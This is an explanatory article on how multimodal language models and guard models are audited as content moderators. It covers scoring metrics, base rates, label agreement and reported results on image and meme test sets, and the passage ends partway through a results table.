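# Auditing multimodal language models as content moderators: how their classification of harmful images and text is tested

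## What these audits test and how decisions are scored

Content moderation means deciding whether posts on an online platform break its rules, and removing, labelling or restricting those that do. On almost all major platforms, software checks posts first, and human reviewers mostly handle edge cases and appeals (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026, *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*). Developers increasingly want that software to be a multimodal model, which is a large language model, of the kind behind ChatGPT, that accepts images as well as text. The same system can then check memes, captioned photographs and written comments.

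The auditor, who may work at a university or for the developer, collects posts, obtains the system's decision on each one and compares it with a standard, usually a reference label. A reference label is the human decision that the audit treats as correct. These audits test how systems classify content. Separate tests cover whether a chatbot will write or draw something harmful when a user asks for it. However, developers built some of the systems described below with chatbots in mind, and this affects how they behave on social media posts.

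### From post to decision

A moderation model takes a post and a policy and returns a label, a score or an explanation. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) define this task formally in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, for classifiers they trained at Meta. They join an instruction, the policy and the content into a single input, q. The model estimates Pr(y = 1 | q), the probability given q that the content violates the policy, where y is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. It returns its written reasoning, a label and the label's probability.

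"Content" can include more than the post. Liu and colleagues print a sample input with fields for the account's name, biography, stated country, follower count and recent posts, all of which may bear on whether something is, for example, a scam. Many test sets contain only an image or a sentence. A system that does badly on those might do better if it also saw the account details, or it might develop new biases from them, and an audit that uses only posts can't show which would happen.

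The form of the output also limits what an auditor can measure. A label may be yes or no, or name one of several harms. A score lets the user of the system decide how cautious to be. An explanation gives a human reviewer something to check, though a sensible explanation doesn't prove that the model reached its label that way.

### Four kinds of system

The oldest systems in these audits are image classifiers that a developer trained to detect a fixed set of harms, such as nudity or gore. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes how such classifiers are usually built. Policy staff write guidelines, annotators use them to label thousands of examples, and a model learns to reproduce the labels. Because the classifier learns the policy only through these examples, changing a rule means relabelling old examples and training again. Palla and colleagues note that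 relabelling is often impractical. Older methods had particular trouble with memes. Many first converted the picture into text features, which lost information, according to the survey *Recent Advances in Online Hate Speech Moderation* (Hee, Sharma and colleagues, 2024).

Guard models are language models that a developer has fine-tuned to label content as safe or unsafe under a set list of harms. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) describes three with different outputs. Meta's Llama Guard 3 returns a safe or unsafe verdict and names one of 14 hazard categories. Google's ShieldGemma takes a short written policy and returns the probability that a text violates it, calculated from how likely the model is to answer "Yes" relative to "No". WildGuard, from the research institute AllenAI, gives three yes-or-no answers: whether a user's request is harmful, whether a chatbot's reply is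 harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. To test WildGuard on a social media post, an auditor has to treat the post as if someone had typed it to a chatbot.

All three of those models read text only. Llama Guard 4 also accepts images. The system that Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) present in *GuardReasoner-Omni* handles video and audio as well, and it writes out its reasoning before the verdict. They object that most earlier detectors for video or audio alone returned only a number, so a human moderator could not check why the system had raised an alarm.

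A moderation API is a hosted service that takes content from a customer and returns harm labels or scores. OpenAI's documentation for its omni-moderation model describes an overall flag, a yes or no for each of 13 categories, and a score between 0 and 1 for each. Only six of the categories, covering violence, self-harm and sexual content, accept images. Hate and harassment are text only, so a picture sent without text gets a score of 0 for hate whatever it depicts, and an auditor should treat that category as untested. OpenAI also plans to keep upgrading the model and warns that customers may need to recalibrate rules that depend on its scores, so audit results go out of date, sometimes without any visible sign.

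The last kind of system is a general multimodal model with a policy prompt, which puts the platform's written rules in the model's instructions. The model interprets these rules afresh for each post. It needs no training on labelled examples, although the prompt may include a few sample posts with the correct answers. The distinction between these systems and guard models is becoming less clear. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which Neumann and colleagues cite, is built for moderation but takes whatever policy the developer supplies.

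### Why platforms are turning to policy prompts

Platform rules have become very long. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the ModerationBench test set, counted 3,014 words in Bluesky's policy, 9,412 in X's, 10,643 in TikTok's and 26,298 in Meta's. About 21,000 of Meta's words explain how to enforce the rules. Fourteen fixed hazard categories cannot cover most of this detail. A trained classifier would also need new labels whenever staff amended a clause, whereas a team that puts its policy in a model's prompt can edit the wording there.

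The retirement of Perspective API is part of the same shift. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched this free service in 2017 to score text for "toxicity", and at its peak it processed 500 million requests a day (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, *Bye Bye Perspective API*, 2026). Newspapers including the *New York Times* built it into their comment systems, and researchers treated it as the standard tool. It took short texts without their context and scored only the first 501 characters. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service stops after December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not directly help users move to another one. Jigsaw explains that AI has advanced and there is "less demand for a standalone tool specific to this area". So the closure is partly a result of the move to language models, and it will push the remaining users toward them too. Chance and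 Chang name several guard models and OpenAI's API as the likely successors.

Meta is the largest platform known to be making the change. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy "more advanced AI systems" for enforcement over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. According to 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report, unnamed sources told the newspaper that large language models had replaced about half of Meta's requests for human review this year, and that the reduction could exceed 90% for some types of content. Neither account mentions policy prompts, but Liu and colleagues drew their three tasks from Meta's production data, and the models in their experiments read the policy as part of the input.

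Policy prompts are attractive mainly because they are convenient, but Palla and colleagues warn that small changes in format, such as using bullet points instead of paragraphs or changing the punctuation, can change a model's decisions. They add that a policy prompt lacks a large set of labelled examples to even out these effects. Neumann and colleagues note that the model's developer also sets instructions, which take priority over the platform's prompt, so the model may not always follow a rule that the prompt states as absolute. An audit result therefore applies to a particular model with a particular prompt, and strictly speaking, rewording the same policy creates a different system.

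### Counting right and wrong decisions

Whatever the system, scoring starts from a two-by-two table, the confusion matrix, which compares its decisions with the reference labels.

| | Reference label: harmful | Reference label: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| System flags the post | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| System lets it pass | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

A false positive is somebody's permitted post taken down or held back. A false negative is a harmful post left up. The standard measures are ratios of these four counts:

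- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged posts that are harmful.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of harmful posts that the system flags.
- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless posts that the system flags.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is the same as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it stays close to the lower of the two. A system that flags everything has perfect recall but a very low F1 on ordinary traffic, where most posts are harmless. The formula excludes true negatives, which are the harmless posts a system correctly leaves alone.

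Macro-F1 partly fixes this. The auditor computes F1 separately for each class, treating that class as the one to find, and takes the unweighted average: macro-F1 = (F1₁ + F1₂ + … + F1ₖ) / k for k classes. Each class counts equally, so "harmless" matters as much as "harmful" in a two-class test, and a rare harm such as threats matters as much as a common one such as pornography in a test with ten kinds of harm. This helps auditors spot neglected categories, but a few posts in a rare class can change the overall score a lot.

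### Thresholds and the ROC curve

A system that returns a score s needs a threshold τ to make a decision, and it flags a post if s ≥ τ. Lowering τ can only add flags, so recall and the false positive rate each rise or stay the same. Liu and colleagues set τ on a separate validation sample, either to meet a target for precision and recall or to reflect the relative severity of false positives and false negatives. An outside auditor often has to choose τ without knowing what the platform would choose. Chance and Chang set thresholds of 0.5 for ShieldGemma's probability and 0.7 for Perspective's identity-attack score. Both thresholds are defensible, but others would have produced different error counts from the same scores.

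One way round the choice is to try every threshold. The receiver operating characteristic curve, or ROC curve, plots recall against the false positive rate as τ runs from its highest value to its lowest. The area under the ROC curve, AUC, sums it up in one number:

AUC = Pr(s₁ > s₀) + ½ Pr(s₁ = s₀)

Here s₁ is the score of a randomly chosen harmful post and s₀ is the score of a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means that every harmful post scores higher than every harmless one, and random scores would give an AUC of 0.5. Because AUC measures only how well a system ranks posts, it does not measure how many mistakes the system makes at the threshold a platform uses.

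Models that reason in writing are harder to score this way. Their reasoning has usually determined the label before they output it, so the label's probability is near 0 or 1 and moving the threshold changes little. Liu and colleagues address this by sampling several lines of reasoning for the same post and averaging the probabilities. A model that returns only a label, with no score, gives a single point on the ROC plot, so an auditor can report its recall and false positive rate but not a meaningful curve.

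### Why the share of harmful posts matters

Recall and the false positive rate each use one column of the confusion matrix. Precision uses both columns, so it depends on the base rate, the share of posts in the sample that are harmful. The effect is large enough that precision measured on a test set can be misleading when applied to a platform with a different base rate.

In a hypothetical example, an auditor runs a system with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate on two samples of 10,000 posts. Harmful posts make up 3% of the first sample and half of the second.

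| Invented example | 3% harmful | 50% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts | 300 | 5,000 |
| Correct flags (TP) | 270 | 4,500 |
| Missed harmful posts (FN) | 30 | 500 |
| False flags (FP) | 485 | 250 |
| Precision | 36% | 95% |
| F1 | 0.51 | 0.92 |

The system has not changed between the columns. In the first sample there are 9,700 harmless posts, and 5% of that many is more than all the harmful posts put together, so nearly two flags in three are wrong. Written generally, with π for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate:

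precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

To reach 90% precision on the first sample at the same recall, the system would have to cut its false flags from 485 to 30, a false positive rate of about 0.3%. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, does not reveal this problem. The system is about 95% accurate on the first sample, but a system that never flagged anything would be 97% accurate.

Test sets are often balanced, or nearly so, because a random sample of 1,000 posts with 3% harmful would contain only about 30 harmful ones, too few to estimate recall precisely. Recall and the false positive rate from a balanced set carry over to a platform if the harmful and harmless posts each resemble those on the platform, but precision and F1 do not carry over even then.

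Scores can be distorted in the same way. Hartmann and colleagues report that, according to Jigsaw's documentation, Perspective's scores are normalised against a set that is half toxic and half not. Even if a score of 0.8 meant an 80% chance of toxicity on that set, it would mean roughly an 11% chance where 3% of the content was toxic.

### What a reference label is worth

Reference labels are judgments that people made under some set of guidelines, but every figure so far was calculated as if they were the truth. Liu and colleagues describe how Meta produces high-quality labels. Policy staff label a few hundred examples to set the standard, train expert reviewers over a couple of months, and then get a few hundred labels a week from them, often after several rounds of correction. Few academic auditors have the resources for that. They more often have two or more people label each post and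 settle disagreements by a vote or by asking one more person.

How far the labellers agreed before the settling is therefore an important number, and raw agreement exaggerates it. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of posts on which they agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same overall flagging rate but assigned flags at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

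Suppose two people label the invented sample with few harmful posts, and each marks 3% of it as harmful. If they chose those posts at random, they would agree on about 94% of the sample (0.03² + 0.97²). If they agree on 96%, kappa is only about 0.31. Both mark the same 100 posts as harmful, and each marks another 200 that the other considers fine. An audit that used the first person's labels would give the second person a recall of 33%.

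That last figure shows why labeller agreement limits what a model's score can mean. When competent people disagree this much, a model with a recall of 40% might be poor, or it might read the policy as another reasonable person would, and readers cannot tell which from the score. A model that matches the reference labels much better than a second human does has probably learned the habits of those particular labellers. A majority vote gives each post a single label, so readers of the final score cannot see where the labellers disagreed.

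Two labellers can agree perfectly and still be wrong if they both misread the policy in the same way or fail to recognise a piece of slang. The labels may also measure something other than what the audit is about. Hartmann and colleagues point out that researchers often tested Perspective's toxicity score against labels for hate speech or offensive language. These are related to toxicity but different from it, so the results showed only how far the scores and labels overlapped.

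### The kinds of audit

Auditors use several designs because each answers different questions. The simplest runs a system on a set of labelled images and records which kinds of harmful image it catches and which it misses. Memes are a harder test because the picture and caption may each be harmless alone but harmful together, so the auditor learns whether the system can combine the two. Tests of policy reasoning give the system explicit rules and check whether its decision follows from them and whether it changes when the rules change.

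Testing fairness requires tighter control over the posts. In a conjoint experiment, the auditor generates posts whose features vary at random, such as the race or gender of the person pictured, and estimates how much each feature changes the decision. Text audits use real sentences or ones written for the test to check whether a system protects some target groups better than others, whether it mistakes a reclaimed slur (one that members of the insulted group use without hostility) for abuse, and whether telling a model to adopt a political viewpoint changes what it flags.

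Comparisons with human judges check the model's decisions against those of several people rather than a single label, which shows whether the model differs from them more than they differ from each other. Audits of a live platform use real traffic, where harmful content appears at its actual rate. They give the best evidence of what a deployed system misses and wrongly removes, but few platforms are open enough to allow them. Developers also publish figures on their own classifiers. They can test on data that outsiders may not see, but they also choose which figures to release.

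## Labelled image sets: which harmful pictures are caught and missed

What a labelled image set can show depends heavily on where its pictures came from and who labelled them. UnsafeBench is a good set to follow from start to finish because its makers documented each step and later researchers still use it. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested five older image classifiers and three general multimodal models, including OpenAI's GPT-4V. Those models are now outdated, but researchers still use the method.

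### Building the set

Qu and colleagues took 11 categories of harm from the content policy that OpenAI had written for its image generator DALL·E: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual, shocking, illegal activity, deception, political, health and spam. They split the definitions into search phrases and had a language model suggest more, which gave them 158 phrases. They used these to search LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion captioned images from the web, and Lexica, a gallery of pictures that people made with image generators, mostly Stable Diffusion. After removing duplicates, they had 12,932 images, 5,815 from LAION-5B and 7,117 from Lexica.

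UnsafeBench leaves out any harmful picture that matches none of its 158 search phrases, however common that picture is on real platforms. Its harmless pictures also came up in searches for something unsafe, so they probably resemble harmful ones more often than pictures in an ordinary feed do. A false positive rate measured on UnsafeBench may therefore be higher than the rate on a platform. The set also can't cover harm that arises only from image and text together, because the systems see each picture without the post around it.

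Two of the researchers independently labelled each image as safe, unsafe or not applicable, and a third voted where they disagreed. They dropped the 2,786 "not applicable" images, most of which were blurred or contained unreadable text, though a platform could not leave such images out. The remaining set had 6,098 safe images and 4,048 unsafe ones (about 40%).

The annotators agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two labellers) of 0.47. If that figure covers all three labels, any two annotators agreed on roughly two images in three, and one person's vote decided many of the rest. Qu and colleagues argue that recognising hate symbols takes expertise and that a small team exposed fewer people to disturbing pictures. Both are good reasons, but the reference labels still reflect the judgment of three colleagues.

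In a second round, the annotators gave each unsafe image one category, choosing the predominant harm if there were several. A photograph of an attack on a worshipper might fit both violence and hate, but it counts towards the score for only one of them.

The categories also make the results harder to apply to social media. DALL·E's policy treated pictures of politicians and ballot boxes as unsafe because OpenAI did not want its generator used for campaigning, but few platforms would remove them. In *SafeVision*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) built VisionHarm-C, whose 15 categories include alcohol, identity cards and rude hand gestures. It classes art that shows an exposed person as normal, whereas Qu and colleagues judged a picture by its content whatever its style, so the same nude painting could be harmless in one set and unsafe in the other. Neither list is a platform's policy, and guard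 models also do badly on the rules that Bluesky enforces.

Labelling 13,000 images by hand is slow, so makers of larger sets now use other models for much of the work. For VisionHarm-T, the larger companion to VisionHarm-C, Xu and colleagues filtered a web collection with a classifier, then used four multimodal models to check whether each remaining picture belonged to its category. They kept only the pictures that passed all four checks. In *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o to label each image separately and discarded images whose two labels differed.

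Both methods discard borderline pictures, the ones human moderators argue about. They can also hide errors that models share. If GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o both miss an obscure hate symbol, the image enters the set labelled as safe, and a better system loses marks for flagging it. Wang and colleagues checked their five-level safety labels against people's judgments on 600 items, a third of them images. The labels matched exactly in 52.5% of cases and came within one level in 83.8%. That is good enough to separate very safe pictures from very unsafe ones, but a score that depends on the middle levels is less reliable.

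### Prompts and answers

A general multimodal model usually replies in sentences, so the auditor has to decide what to ask and how to read the reply. Qu and colleagues wrote three prompts. The first told the model to classify the image as safe or unsafe. The second added the definition of the category being tested, and the third also told the model to forget its own definition of unsafe images.

GPT-4V's overall F1 on the same pictures and labels was 0.61 with the first prompt, 0.68 with the second and 0.71 with the third. A difference that large could easily determine which of two models scores higher. For the final results, the researchers took a majority vote over the three answers, which gave 0.709, no better than the best single prompt. Classifying 1,000 images with GPT-4V cost about $20 and took 50 minutes, and asking about each image more than once adds to the cost.

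The researchers trained a small language model, RoBERTa, to sort the replies into safe, unsafe and uncertain. About 0.1% were uncertain, and the researchers assigned those at random. Their treatment of refusals mattered more. When a model declined to answer, they counted the image as unsafe, reasoning that it had triggered the model's internal safeguards. That is sensible for many pictures, but a model that refuses often gets credit for catching harmful images it never assessed, and its refusals on harmless images count as false alarms.

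Xu and colleagues used a cruder method for the multimodal models in their comparison, searching each reply for keywords. This could give the wrong result when a reply mentions a harm in order to rule it out.

The format of an auditor's questions also affects how well a model appears to perform. InternVL2.5-26B, an open model, was one of the four models that had to approve every harmful image in VisionHarm-T. When Xu and colleagues later tested it on the finished set, it chose the right category only 53% of the time, probably because the filter had asked for a yes or no about one category, while the test made it choose among ten.

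### Which harms systems miss

The systems tested in UnsafeBench did best on sexual and shocking images, with an average F1 close to 0.8. They did worse on hate, harassment and self-harm, for which Qu and colleagues report averages below 0.6 in their summary and below 0.5 in their detailed results. The individual scores support the lower figure, averaging about 0.35 for hate, 0.43 for harassment and 0.50 for self-harm. GPT-4V, the best system overall, scored 0.85 on sexual images and 0.42 on hateful ones.

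GPT-4V missed only 14% of the hateful images, but its F1 was low because it also flagged 43% of the harmless images in that part of the test. Q16, an older classifier that sorts images into morally positive and negative, had the highest F1 for hate, 0.53. It missed 31% of the hateful images but wrongly flagged only 17% of the harmless ones.

The low share of hateful images in the hate test also lowered both F1 scores. The error rates and F1 scores imply that this share was about 16%. Had it been half, the same error rates would have given each system an F1 of about 0.75. Some of the apparent gap between sexual and hateful images may therefore come from what the searches happened to return, but the rest looks real. Q16 and GPT-4V both passed 58 hateful images as safe, including pictures with swastika tattoos and a well-known antisemitic caricature. *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged* (Li,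 Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that models also often miss disguised harmful content that people recognise easily.

A more recent test, *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026), reports precision and recall separately, which makes it easier to see what kind of mistake each system makes. Eight people rated 1,500 synthetic images, with at least four rating each image. They scored five harms separately, so a picture could count as both violent and hateful. Agreement between raters (kappa) was 0.80 or higher for sexual content, violence and self-harm, and about 0.6 for hate and stereotypes. All eight raters had a Greek cultural background, which probably matters little for gore but could matter a good deal for stereotypes.

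The researchers ran three moderation tools on the images: OpenAI's moderation API, Amazon's Rekognition image analysis service, and Google's ShieldGemma, which also has an image version. They flagged an image when its score passed 0.5.

| Precision / recall | OpenAI | Rekognition | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 98% / 30% | 65% / 71% | 10% / 20% |
| Violence | 93% / 69% | 94% / 63% | 59% / 37% |
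| Self-harm | 93% / 15% | 18% / 65% | 9% / 59% |
| Hate | 4% / 4% | 100% / 7% | 22% / 56% |
| Stereotypes | 5% / 8% | 0% / 0% | 10% / 32% |

Giakoumoglou and colleagues summarise this as high precision with low recall. That description fits OpenAI's API on the first three harms and Rekognition on hate. It doesn't fit ShieldGemma, because nine out of ten images it flagged as sexual were not, and it missed four-fifths of the sexual images.

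Many of the misses by OpenAI's API come from its 0.5 threshold. The API's AUC was between 0.92 and 0.95 for sexual, violent and self-harm images, so it nearly always scored a harmful picture higher than a harmless one, but often not above 0.5. The percentages imply that it flagged 14 of about 94 self-harm images, with one false alarm. A customer could catch many more by lowering the threshold, but the number of extra false alarms would depend on the customer's own traffic.

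Changing the threshold would not help with hate and stereotypes, because neither OpenAI's API nor ShieldGemma has an image category for either. The researchers instead used the highest score from any category each tool did have. OpenAI's 4% recall for hate therefore mostly reflects how often a hateful picture was also violent or sexual enough to be flagged under another category.

### Real and AI-generated pictures

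UnsafeBench includes real images from LAION-5B and synthetic ones from Lexica, so it can also test whether systems handle both equally well. Several did worse on synthetic images. On sexual content, the safety filter that comes with Stable Diffusion fell from an F1 of 0.83 on real images to 0.73 on synthetic ones. A detector from LAION's makers fell from 0.78 to 0.68, and the nudity detector NudeNet fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The LAION detector and NudeNet were trained only on real images.

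When Qu and colleagues examined the mistakes, they noticed that many generated images were in an artistic style and many were grids of several small pictures. To test whether these features caused the errors, the researchers took real images that the classifiers had got right and made versions with more of each feature. The classifiers generally did worse as the changes increased. This comparison used only 17 original pictures, so it supports the explanation but does not show how large the effect is.

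Three other systems did better on generated images than on real ones: MultiHeaded, a classifier trained entirely on generated images, and the open multimodal models LLaVA and InstructBLIP. LLaVA's overall F1 was 0.43 on real images and 0.63 on generated ones. GPT-4V's was almost the same on both, at 0.71, although its results for individual categories rose or fell a lot. Generated images are evidently not harder for every system, and differences in training data seem to explain much of the variation.

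Giakoumoglou and colleagues suggest that recall was low partly because their images were synthetic. Their test can't show whether this is true, because it included no real images to compare with the 1,500 synthetic ones. The high AUC of OpenAI's API is evidence against it, at least for sexual content, violence and self-harm.

### Newer guard models, at home and away

Researchers who build an image test set often train a guard model on similar data and then report that it outperforms other models, as Xu and colleagues did with SafeVision. They measured accuracy, here the share of images that a system put in the right category, including a "safe" category.

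| Accuracy | VisionHarm-T | VisionHarm-C | UnsafeBench | LLaVAGuard's set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeVision-8B | 92.0% | 91.3% | 71.4% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4o | 83.4% | 75.8% | 70.3% | 65.8% |
| LLaVAGuard-34B | 72.7% | 54.5% | 61.6% | 68.8% |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 53.4% | 75.1% | 64.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 (11B) | 28.4% | 47.5% | 48.4% | 21.4% |

SafeVision led GPT-4o by 9 and 16 points on the two sets its developers built, and by 1 point on UnsafeBench. It also had a large lead on the set from LLaVAGuard, an earlier guard model, but that set has nearly the same categories as VisionHarm-T. SafeVision's training seems to carry over best to sets with similar definitions of harm. It is also faster than GPT-4o on every set, taking about 0.3 seconds per image instead of 5.

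Qu and colleagues had found the same thing with their own guard model, a version of LLaVA fine-tuned on UnsafeBench. On UnsafeBench images held back from training, it scored 0.84 and GPT-4V scored 0.72. On five image sets from other sources, it averaged 0.84 and GPT-4V averaged 0.83. Much of its advantage on UnsafeBench probably came from learning how those three annotators decided which images were unsafe.

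A single accuracy figure can also hide which harms a set contains. Of the 2,454 test images in VisionHarm-T, 1,155 fall under weapons and substance abuse, a category that includes cigarettes and alcohol. Only 72 show hate and 15 show self-harm. A system could misclassify all 87 hate and self-harm images and lose less than four percentage points of accuracy.

Xu and colleagues also tested Microsoft's Azure image moderation service, which scored zero on sets of weapons and cigarettes. Azure has no category for either. It covers only hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, so the zero scores don't measure how well it recognises those harms.

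Llama Guard 3's 47.5% on VisionHarm-C is more worrying. A system that called every picture normal would get the same score, because 1,359 of the 2,863 pictures are normal. Wang and colleagues found something similar in the SafeAtlas-VL tests, where they scored guard models by F1 on three sets of images with no accompanying request. Llama Guard 3's vision model scored 0 on all three, so it correctly flagged practically nothing. Its successor, Llama Guard 4, scored between 0.18 and 0.26.

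Meta built these models to check chatbot conversations, so a picture by itself is an unusual input for them. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety also does worse without accompanying text. It scored between 0.79 and 0.88 on three sets that pair each image with a written request, and between 0.27 and 0.50 on the three without. Guards like these appear to rely heavily on the text. A platform that wants to screen uploaded photographs should test them on photographs, because a good score on chatbot requests may not carry over.

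The best guards do considerably better on images alone, though none is close to perfect. Wang and colleagues trained their own, SafeAtlas Guard, in three sizes, and the largest scored 0.68, 0.72 and 0.74 on the three sets. Rivals narrowly beat it on the two sets that came from other researchers. ProGuard-7B reached 0.70 on one, and LLaVAGuard reached 0.76 on its own test set. SafeAtlas Guard also had an advantage because it returns a continuous score, which let Wang and colleagues choose its threshold for each set on validation data. A guard that only answers safe or unsafe can't be adjusted this way.

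### False alarms on harmless pictures

The accuracy and F1 scores above don't show how many ordinary pictures a system would block. The most direct evidence comes from *Omni-UBench* by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different group from the makers of SafeAtlas-VL. They gathered about 184,000 samples from 37 existing sources and tested seven general models and eight guards that take text, images, audio and video. The samples are chatbot queries, not social media posts, so the exact rates won't transfer to a platform, but the harmless images among them are a useful check on how often models block ordinary pictures.

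Some of the harmless pictures came from MME, a general test that asks ordinary questions about ordinary pictures. Eleven of the 15 models correctly labelled at least 88% of these as safe. Two small general models, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B and Phi-4-Multimodal, labelled only 7% as safe. The Qwen model caught 87% of the queries in a set that pairs unsafe images with harmless text, but it flagged the harmless MME pictures even more often.

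GuardReasoner-Omni, the guard from Zhu and colleagues that writes out its reasoning, is less extreme. Its two versions caught at least 99% of those unsafe images and wrongly flagged about a fifth of the harmless MME queries. If only 3% of inputs were harmful, as in the earlier invented example, about 87% of flags would be wrong at that false positive rate, even if the guard caught every harmful one.

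Wang and colleagues then made the harmless queries harder by pairing ordinary pictures with text that sounded suspicious but was also harmless. The models flagged 46% of these on average. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 37%, and GuardReasoner-Omni flagged around 70%. The larger version of another guard, OmniGuard, flagged only 3%, but it had also missed 29% of the unsafe images. The wording evidently influenced many of the decisions more than the picture did.

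In the last of these tests, the researchers replaced the images with blank ones. The models wrongly flagged 26% of them on average, but hardly any model was near that figure. Six flagged none, while Qwen2.5-Omni-3B flagged 99% and the guard model MultiGuard flagged 79%.

Training a model specifically for moderation did not reliably fix this. The researchers fine-tuned one of the larger general models, Qwen3-Omni-30B, on data from their own collection. The fine-tuned model caught 70% of the unsafe images paired with harmless text, up from 57%, and almost entirely stopped flagging ordinary MME pictures. But its false alarm rate rose from 25% to 47% on harmless pictures with suspicious text, and from 19% to 49% on blank images.

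## Memes and posts whose harm depends on image and text together

A meme can be harmful even when its image and text are each harmless alone. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues at Facebook, 2020) gives the example of a skunk photograph captioned "love the way you smell today", which is an insult when the meme is aimed at somebody. The researchers invented this example to avoid printing real hate speech. Image-only datasets such as UnsafeBench can't test whether a model recognises harm that depends on combining image and text.

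A platform that checks pictures and text separately, and removes a post if either check flags it, can't catch the skunk meme without also removing harmless posts. Flagging the caption would also remove the same words over a picture of roses, and flagging the skunk picture would also remove a post that pairs it with "skunks have a very particular smell".

Averaging the scores of separate image and caption classifiers barely improves on the caption classifier alone. On a balanced test set, Kiela and colleagues' caption-only classifier labelled 62.8% of memes correctly. Averaging its scores with those of an image classifier raised this to 63.2%, while the best model that processed picture and caption together reached 69.5%.

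### Matched harmless versions

Kiela and colleagues started with more than a million images posted in public US social media groups. They kept English-language memes and removed any with slurs, since a slur makes the text hateful by itself. Annotators then rebuilt each meme using a licensed stock photograph that preserved its meaning, and other annotators rated it against a written definition of hate speech. For each hateful meme, annotators looked for the smallest change to the picture or caption that would make it harmless. The researchers call these harmless versions "benign confounders".

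The Hateful Memes dataset contains 10,000 memes. In its test set, 40% are hateful only when the image and text are combined, and 10% are hateful because of the image or text alone. Another 20% are hateful memes made harmless by changing the image, 20% are hateful memes made harmless by changing the caption, and 10% are unrelated harmless memes.

A model given only captions must classify a hateful meme and its harmless version with a new picture the same way, so it gets one of them wrong. If the test set includes a separate hateful original for every new-picture version, a caption-only model can't score above 80%. The same reasoning applies to a model given only pictures. The image-only classifiers scored about 53%, barely better than guessing.

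Recent scores still fall below that 80% ceiling. *FBHM* (Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues, 2026) reports 74% for GPT-5-mini on Hateful Memes. That score doesn't prove that the model combines picture and caption. The standard scoring treats each meme separately, whereas a stricter audit would give credit only when the model correctly labels both the hateful meme and its harmless version.

Disagreement about the labels also makes high scores harder to interpret. Annotators agreed fairly well (kappa 0.68), but a new group that labelled the test set matched the reference labels on only 84.7% of memes.

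### Implicit toxicity

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ShieldVLM*, extended the idea beyond hate speech. They define multimodal implicit toxicity as content whose text and image each appear benign but convey a hazard when combined. They describe five ways this can happen:

- The picture changes what a word refers to, as when "odd clothing" appears with ethnic dress.
- The picture supplies a setting that makes an ordinary act offensive, such as telling jokes at a funeral.
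- A symbol or slang term stands for something else, such as a clown used to express contempt.
- The combination hints at an intention, as when "follow someone" appears with a shadowy figure.
- The harm depends on cultural knowledge, such as knowing that chrysanthemums at a wedding suggest mourning in some cultures.

The dataset has 2,100 harmful image-text pairs in seven categories, from discrimination to misinformation. Half are statements like those on social media and half are prompts to a chatbot. Only 33 of the 1,050 statements came from an existing meme collection. For the rest, GPT-4o generated harmful scenarios and split each one into a harmless caption and a harmless image description, from which Stable Diffusion generated the image. GPT-4o and then human annotators checked that the image and text were each harmless alone but harmful together.

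The test on statements used 210 harmful and 210 harmless pairs of image and text, with the harm in the harmful pairs left implicit. OpenAI's moderation API classified 50.1% of the pairs correctly, because it flagged almost nothing and half the pairs were harmless. It scored 81.2% on openly toxic posts from older collections. GPT-4o scored 74.9% on the implicit statements and 92.0% on the openly toxic posts. ShieldVLM, the guard model that Cui and colleagues trained on their own data, scored 89.1% and 94.3%.

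The API's failure is convincing, but ShieldVLM's lead is less convincing. The model's harmless training statements came from MS-COCO, a collection of ordinary captioned photographs, while most of the harmful ones had synthetic pictures. If the harmless test statements came from a similar source, a model could do well by distinguishing photographs from generated images.

One of the researchers' own experiments supports this. When they trained ShieldVLM to give a label without reasoning first, its average accuracy fell only from 85.0% to 84.2% on implicit toxicity, but from 89.2% to 83.7% on open toxicity. They suspect that the model had learned "somewhat superficial patterns". Matching the harmful examples with harmless versions that used the same style of picture would have prevented this.

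### The 2026 retest on HarMeme

HarMeme is a dataset of real memes about COVID-19, with 354 in its test set. Its annotators labeled each meme very harmful, partially harmful or harmless. Most researchers merge the first two labels into "harmful", according to *Improving Multimodal Hateful Meme Detection Exploiting LMM-Generated Knowledge* (2025), so that category includes some fairly mild memes.

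In *Small Cues, Big Consequences*, Sharma and Patil (2026) ran four general multimodal models on the test set. They chose the models from a leaderboard in April 2026, and newer models may do better. Each model received the picture, its text and a one-sentence definition of harm, with no labelled examples, and had to answer with only 1 or 0. The last column of the table gives the number of tokens, the word fragments developers usually charge for.

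| | Accuracy | AUC | Tokens per meme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 0.78 | 271 |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.5% | 0.61 | 311 |
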